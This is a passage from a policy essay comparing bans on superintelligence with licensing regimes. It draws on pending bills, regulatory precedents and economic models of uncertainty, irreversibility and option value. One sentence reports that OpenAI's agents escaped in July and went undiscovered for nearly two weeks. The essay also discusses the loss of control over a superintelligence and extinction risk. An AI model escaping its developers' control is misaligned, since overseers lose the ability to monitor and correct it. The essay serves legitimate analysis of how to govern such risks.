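Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy, and asked how anyone could show superintelligence to be safe without building it. Supporters can point out that engineers often gain confidence in a large system from theory and smaller versions. Nuclear engineers, for example, can learn how a full-sized reactor behaves in a meltdown without causing one, because well-tested physics connects small experiments to large reactors. But AI researchers have no comparable theory yet, so Ball's question has no good answer. That is a reason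 to doubt that the ban would end soon, though supporters also see it as a reason for the ban.

### Whether a ban with an exit is really a licence

A law could forbid anyone to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, or forbid anyone to build it without first satisfying a regulator that it is safe. Under either rule, building it is lawful only if somebody accepts the evidence of safety. On this view, a ban with exit conditions is a permission regime whose standard nobody has written yet, and its supporters have only postponed the question of what "adequate" means.

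Conversely, a licensing law that demands proof no developer can give is a ban in practice. The Sanders–Casar bill openly moves from a ban to licensing, since its pause would become a system of charters once the department wrote the rules that the sponsors had left out.

Even so, defenders of a ban can still argue that it changes what happens while people are uncertain. If the evidence on a model were evenly balanced, the FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the Commerce Secretary had grounds to intervene, whereas a ban would keep it illegal. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders emphasises that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped in July. If a company can miss something that large, it seems reasonable to make it prove that a model is safe, rather than leave the government to prove that the model is dangerous.

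That is a good argument against the FRONTIER Act, but a weaker one against drug-style approval, which also keeps a product off the market while doubts remain. Even when a rule is a ban, who must prove what depends on what Congress wrote about evidence. The EPA lost in court over its 1989 asbestos ban because the law required the agency to justify the rule. Under the Delaney Clause, by contrast, one convincing animal study could be enough to keep an additive out of food.

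A ban puts less pressure on officials than an approval system does. An approval agency has to decide on applications, often by a deadline, from companies that have already spent heavily on the product. FDA reviewers seem to have approved some drugs too hastily in that position. Under a long ban, investors have little reason to fund a product that nobody can legally sell, so there would be fewer finished models and less money behind the demand to release them. The disadvantage is that nobody might be responsible for checking whether the conditions for ending the ban have been met. A law could solve that by requiring a public review, perhaps every two years, and keeping the ban in force unless the reviewers recommended lifting it.

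The ozone exemptions suggest another way to write an exit from a ban. Applicants had to show that they needed CFCs and had no substitute, which a panel of experts could judge. They did not have to show that CFCs were harmless, which would have been impossible. An AI law could similarly let a public laboratory train a forbidden model for vaccine research if no smaller or more specialised model would do. But a few thousand tonnes of CFCs for inhalers did little damage to the ozone layer, whereas a single exempted model could cause a catastrophe if it escaped. The laboratory would therefore have to prove safety as well as need, and would face the same difficulty as any other licence applicant.

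### Lost benefits, hidden projects and foreign rivals

Schlangen objects that the bill would punish people for what AI might do instead of for harm it has done. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". A permanent ban would rule out any cures and inventions that only superintelligence could provide. The precursor list would also take away models that people rely on now.

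Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice some benefits. They would reduce the loss by leaving existing models in use and exempting specialised AI, which would preserve a good deal of scientific work. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, so a similar project would not need approval under Scher and colleagues' draft. But specialised models are a much poorer substitute for an assistant that can do almost any office job, and the loss would grow with every improvement that the ban prevented.

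They defend the sacrifice by pointing to the size of the danger. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. These estimates are little more than informed guesses, but some of the people making them build the technology. Multiple employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the present course is an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

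Others argue that AI could solve the safety problem during a short pause by doing the research faster than people can. Scher and colleagues reply that the early systems might not be trustworthy enough, and that people would struggle to check their work. Researchers could still try this with existing models under a ban on stronger ones. If it worked, it would start to build the record of solved problems that Scher and colleagues want before the ban ends.

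Kapoor and Narayanan object that, as training gets cheaper, licensing would force governments into ever more intrusive surveillance. This objection applies at least as strongly to a ban. Scher and colleagues would track chips from the few factories that make them, watch for unusual power consumption, interview researchers and reward whistleblowers. They concede that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse because one to ten people might otherwise control superintelligence. That comparison depends on superintelligence being close and controllable by its makers, so someone who doubts either has less reason to accept the surveillance.

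The ozone treaty shows that even a successful ban needs an independent way to detect violations. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The researchers could detect and trace the emissions because the gas was in the air, where any laboratory could measure it. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace, although a large one needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips.

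The most politically powerful objection to a ban is that it would move development abroad. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Roll Call reports that Casar admits some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors answer that their bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. A few politicians elsewhere want the same thing. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, though Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

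Scher and colleagues largely agree with the critics. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if the two countries agreed to pause together, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years unless they enforced the pause everywhere. The Sanders–Casar pause would nevertheless begin at once, before anyone had negotiated a treaty. On that estimate, American diplomats would have about half a year to reach one before the country lost its lead.

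## Comparing a ban with a licence when the specification may be wrong

A licensing regime can mistakenly let a dangerous system through or refuse a safe one. A ban that everyone obeys lets no dangerous system through, but it also gives up every safe one. A simple mathematical model can show how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a ban to be the better choice.

Suppose a share *p* of the AI systems that developers want to release is dangerous. The licensing rule covers a share *v* of the real dangers, so its specification gap is 1 − *v*. If the rule covers a danger, the tests catch it with probability *s*. A safe system is wrongly refused a licence with probability *f*. Releasing a safe system brings a benefit *B*, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss *L*.

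The regulator stops a dangerous system only if the rule covers the danger and the tests catch it, which happens with probability *sv*. The average value of licensing, per system, is therefore

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *sv*)*L*.

A fully obeyed ban is worth zero because it brings neither benefits nor losses. It is better than the licence when *L*/*B*, the size of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe system, is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) divided by *p*(1 − *sv*).

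### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In this example, 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous (*p* = 0.10). The tests catch 95 per cent of the dangers they cover and reject 10 per cent of safe systems. Nobody knows the true figures for AI, so these only illustrate how the quantities combine.

| Licence | Safe systems released | Dangerous systems released | Ban is better if *L*/*B* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
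| Covers every danger | 810 | 5 | 162 |
| Covers 70 per cent of dangers | 810 | 33.5 | 24 |
| Covers 70 per cent and never misses a covered danger | 810 | 30 | 27 |
| Covers 90 per cent | 810 | 14.5 | 56 |
| Covers 70 per cent, with a stricter pass mark | 630 | 30.7 | 21 |

If a safe system is worth $500 billion, a ban is better than the complete rule only when a catastrophe would cost more than $81 trillion. For the rule that covers 70 per cent of dangers, that threshold falls to about $12 trillion.

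Making the tests perfect barely helps here, because most of the dangerous systems that get through have dangers the tests don't cover. This result depends on the values chosen for *s* and *v*, which enter the formula only as a product. If a rule covered 95 per cent of dangers but its tests caught only 70 per cent of those, better tests would help more than wider coverage. But some of the hardest problems in testing AI, such as anticipating attackers' new methods, are problems of coverage.

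The last row shows what may happen if worried officials raise the pass mark without widening the rule. The tests catch 99 per cent of covered dangers, but 30 per cent of safe systems fail them. The higher pass mark blocks 180 more safe systems and stops about three more dangerous ones, which makes a ban look better by comparison.

The answer also depends heavily on *p*. If only one system in 100 were dangerous, the ban would do better than the 70 per cent rule only when *L*/*B* was above about 266. Two people who agree about every fault in a licensing law could therefore still disagree about a ban because they estimate *p* differently.

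### Evasion at home and abroad

Some developers would ignore a ban. Suppose they release 200 of the 1,000 systems untested, about 180 of them safe and 20 dangerous, but everyone would obey a licence. The ban then prevents only 13.5 more dangerous releases than the 70 per cent licence and gives up 630 more safe ones, so it is better only if *L*/*B* is above about 47.

If a fifth of developers evaded the licence too, the same 200 systems would be released under either rule, and the threshold would return to 24. If half as many developers evaded the licence as the ban, the threshold would be about 32. Fewer people would probably break the law under a licence, because they could release a system legally. But a secret project is easier to hide in a country full of licensed data centres than in one where any large purchase of chips looks suspicious.

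If more than about a third of developers evade the ban, it leads to the release of a greater number of dangerous systems than the licence does, and it is not justified, however large the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. This threshold falls as the licence's rule covers more of the dangers. If the rule covers 90 per cent of them, the threshold is 14.5 per cent of developers.

A foreign rival that builds systems banned at home has much the same effect, except that the rival may keep the benefits. If the government imposing the ban counted none of the benefits from those 200 systems, the threshold would rise from 47 to 60.

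*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the model, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning. If only one state could build superintelligence, the attempt would not be worth a 15 per cent risk if the catastrophe were more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory was good. But a state that pauses alone still faces the risk its rival creates and loses the chance to win. Each state therefore has a much stronger self-interested reason to support a moratorium when it expects the other to keep to it.

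That expectation may not last. In the main version of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years of full compliance, because computing power keeps growing. The two sides propose a 36-month pause, but the agreement can support a review date no later than about month 19. Matched safety research extends that to about month 25. These figures depend on many assumptions about payoffs and monitoring, but they suggest that a government should not count on a long pause for time to write a better rule.

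### Pausing until the rule improves

A government can also ban new systems for a while and license them later. Suppose the pause loses a tenth of the benefits and raises the rule's coverage from 70 to 90 per cent. Licensing after the pause is then worth 0.729*B* − 0.0145*L* per system, compared with 0.81*B* − 0.0335*L* for licensing at once. The pause is better if *L*/*B* is above about 4.3. A permanent ban is better than both options only if *L*/*B* is above about 50.

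The research might fail, and if the government learns nothing from the pause, it loses a tenth of the benefits. When a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe system is good, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of reaching 90 per cent coverage is more than about 43 per cent.

A longer pause gives up more of the benefits, and each further tenth given up raises the threshold by another 4.3. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

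The economic theory behind this goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered the development of a natural area. Keeping a forest has extra value if the owner may learn something useful before deciding whether to clear it, because a cleared forest can't be restored the next year. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*. It exists even if the owner doesn't mind risk, because it comes from being able to make a better choice later.

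A pause has the same option value in the AI model. If *L*/*B* is 30, licensing under the 70 per cent rule loses 0.195*B* per system on average, so a ban looks best. But suppose a pause has an even chance of raising coverage to 90 per cent. If it succeeds, the government can license and gain 0.294*B*. If it fails, the government can keep the ban and lose nothing more. The pause is therefore worth 0.147*B* on average, compared with zero for a permanent ban. Because a ban has this option value only if the government can lift it, there is good reason to write exit conditions into the law.

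Finding out how good a rule is can be worth as much as improving it. Suppose the government thinks its rule is equally likely to cover 40 per cent of dangers or all of them. The average is still 70 per cent, and because the formula is linear in *v*, the uncertainty doesn't change the choice between licensing now and a permanent ban. But if the government learned the true coverage during a pause, it could license if the rule was complete and keep the ban otherwise. With *L*/*B* at 30, the pause is then worth about 0.29*B*, almost the same as with a certain improvement to 90 per cent. Money for measuring the coverage of tests may therefore be as well spent as money for better safeguards.

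Quasi-option value is easy to overstate. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the original result but stress that an irreversible action can still be right. The possibility of learning only weakens the case for taking it now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which this value favoured more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For AI, quasi-option value may likewise matter less than the estimates of *p* and *L*, which differ enormously.

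Waiting can cause irreversible harm too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids irrecoverable spending but lets warming continue. Similarly, a pause on AI could delay a medicine, and people who needed it could die before the pause ended.

### Whether regulators learn from time or from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic argument for adopting AI slowly. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, the sectors that use it suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back.

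Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger merely because time passes. In their example, the chance of a disaster ever happening starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers the chance from 20 to about 8 per cent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, their formula implies that only about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched to it even by then. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

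Adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology grows at 3.8 per cent. Surprisingly, faster growth should lead to slower adoption when the potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. Where damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should lead to faster adoption.

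In the model, firms that don't bear the full damage adopt the technology too quickly, which is also a reason to regulate. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can improve on this with a temporary, partial ban, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen far enough. They also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. This fits the formula for licensing, in which better coverage reduces the need to wait.

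In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reaches a different conclusion because he makes a different assumption about how society learns. In his model, the regulator sees evidence of harm only if people use AI, and wider use makes that evidence more likely to appear.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 4. A government that ignores the chance to learn should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. Now suppose the probability is 26 per cent, and the government gives the second period 90 per cent of the weight of the first. Full adoption loses 0.04 on average in the first period, but reveals whether AI is harmful. If the government can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.67, so immediate full adoption is clearly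 best. If the government can't withdraw it, the best initial level under Gans's formula is about 47 per cent of full adoption.

Fisher and Hanemann had already distinguished, in environmental economics, between learning that requires development and learning that does not. An oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it. Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Researchers can study safeguards on existing models, but some failures appear only when a model is widely used.

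Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, from which a country can usually recover. His argument is convincing for those harms but much less so for a catastrophe, since the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself.

A limited release may be the best compromise for harms between these extremes. Suppose officials can raise coverage from 70 to 90 per cent only by licensing a tenth of the systems now and studying them, while the rest lose a tenth of their benefits by waiting. If *L*/*B* is 10, the limited release is worth about 0.57*B* per system, compared with 0.48*B* for licensing everything at once and 0.39*B* for a complete pause in which nobody learns anything. But a limited release is sensible only if the country could survive a dangerous system among those licensed first.

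### Setting a limit or charging for the risk

A government could also discourage dangerous systems by making developers pay for the risk they create. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a planner who sets a price and lets a producer decide how much to make with one who orders a fixed quantity. The producer knows its own costs, but the planner can only estimate them and cannot change the decision for some time.

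Weitzman assumed that the costs and benefits follow simple curves near the best quantity and that the planner's errors about costs and about benefits are unrelated. The advantage of a price over a quantity is then

σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / 2*C*″².

Here σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of producing one more unit, and *C*″ is how quickly that cost rises with output. *B*″ is how quickly the benefit of another unit changes with output, and it is negative because that benefit falls. (*B* is a curve here, unlike the single benefit in the licensing model.) The price is better when the cost of another unit changes faster than its benefit, and the quantity is better when the benefit changes faster.

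Pollution illustrates the difference. A tax works well if a little more pollution always does a little more harm, because firms can find the cheapest reductions. But if a slight increase would make a river unsafe to swim in, the planner should fix the limit, because a tax set slightly too low could let pollution exceed it. Weitzman thought cautious planners would often prefer quantities because they better avoid "very bad planning mistakes". Prices have an advantage when many independent producers have different costs, because the producers with the lowest costs then do the most. Frontier AI has few developers, so that advantage is small.

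This supports a firm limit on AI if going slightly too far could be disastrous, but it doesn't show that the limit should be zero. A licence also differs from a price, because a regulator can refuse a system no matter how much the developer would pay.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to pauses when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Developers build up safety knowledge with computing power that they could otherwise use to advance the frontier. A risk ceiling fixes the danger that a government will accept but leaves the length of the pause uncertain. A deadline of, say, three years limits how long customers wait, but the pause ends whatever researchers have learned, so the model may still be dangerous.

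In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome, rather than the best average outcome, when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will find out. In their model, the developer learns privately as it develops a technology, and nobody can undo that development. The regulator would always prefer to stop at least as early as the developer.

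Under the resulting rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, then no further tax on development until it reaches a hard limit. Before the limit, it can stop in response to bad news, and whenever it wants to stop, the regulator also wants it to. At the limit it must stop, however optimistic it is.

The limit exists because a developer can be just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator would stop. Suppose the developer gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. A developer that is 51 per cent sure of safety will continue for as long as it can. Suppose harmful technology also imposes a loss on everyone else equal to 0.01 times the square of the number of units. At the same probability, the best stopping point for society is about two units. After 100 units, society's expected net loss is 47, and it keeps growing if nobody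 stops the developer.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax on each unit of development can fail in the same way, because the developer may become a little more confident after each stage without a disaster and keep paying the tax. This is their main disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that a tax suited to each sector could produce the best result. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the government knows the possible damage in each sector and learns as much as the firms do, while Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that it does not know what the developer has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption seems closer to frontier AI, since a developer can test a model internally for months before an outsider sees it.

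The rule allows development up to a limit and forbids it beyond that, much like the limits on computing power in some proposed bans. The regulator may raise or lower the limit only in response to what it has learned itself, so it should not relax the limit just because the developer says it is more confident. This is an argument for government testing, though it needs a measure of development that developers can't evade.

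Planning for the worst case can also make a government much more cautious. Suppose a licensing rule might cover anything from 40 per cent of dangers to all of them. If the government assumes 40 per cent, a ban is better once *L*/*B* is above about 13. If it assumes the average, 70 per cent, the threshold rises to 24. Koh and Sanguanmoo's method suits a regulator that can't attach probabilities to what it doesn't know, but a regulator with reasonable estimates would give up some benefits by ignoring them.

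### When to decide what the rule means

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice of legal wording as a question of when to gather information. He calls a law a *rule* if its content is set before people act, as with a speed limit, and a *standard* if its content is set afterwards, as when a court decides whether someone drove at an unreasonable speed. (A performance standard is different, since it can set an exact number in advance.) A detailed rule takes more effort to write, but people can then apply it repeatedly without working out the answer again.

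Suppose a precise AI rule costs $50 million to write, and applying a vague standard costs an extra $2 million each time. The rule is cheaper after 25 uses. Frontier AI has few developers, and the rule might be obsolete before anyone had used it 25 times, which favours a standard such as "adequate". But if a court decides that the safeguards were inadequate only after a catastrophe, it is too late to prevent it. For the standard to prevent harm, someone has to decide what it requires before release, as the FRONTIER Act's assessors might do.

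Kaplow also separates this question from how simple or detailed a law is. A ban on training above a fixed amount of computing power is a simple rule, but a ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research is partly a standard, because of the word "greatly".

Kaplow compares laws by the total cost of making, applying and obeying them, and by how well people behave under them. Weitzman compares what happens when a planner sets the wrong price with what happens when the planner sets the wrong quantity. For AI, Kaplow's comparison can count against a detailed rule, because rapid change makes the rule not worth its cost, while Weitzman's can favour a firm limit, because a small mistake could be dangerous. A simple, temporary limit would address both concerns, but it would also stop many safe systems.

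### Losses with no upper limit

The licensing model assumes that the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is large but finite. If *L* could include human extinction, many people would reject any finite value for it. In their view, a ban that everyone obeyed would be better than any licence that allowed even one dangerous system.

If both policies can lead to a limitless loss, the sensible comparison is between their chances of causing it, and an imperfect ban may not be the safer policy. If a fifth of developers evaded the ban, 20 dangerous systems per 1,000 would be released, against 33.5 under a licence with 70 per cent coverage. If coverage rose to 90 per cent, the figure for the licence would fall to 14.5, making it safer than the ban.

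A ban may also leave people exposed to other dangers that AI could have reduced, such as a natural pandemic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with technical progress, and a pause reduces only the second. A ban would be no safer than the 70 per cent licence if giving up a system left a 3.35 per cent chance of an equally terrible loss that the system would have prevented. Few people would put the figure that high for a single AI system, but a permanent ban would also give up the protection from every later system.
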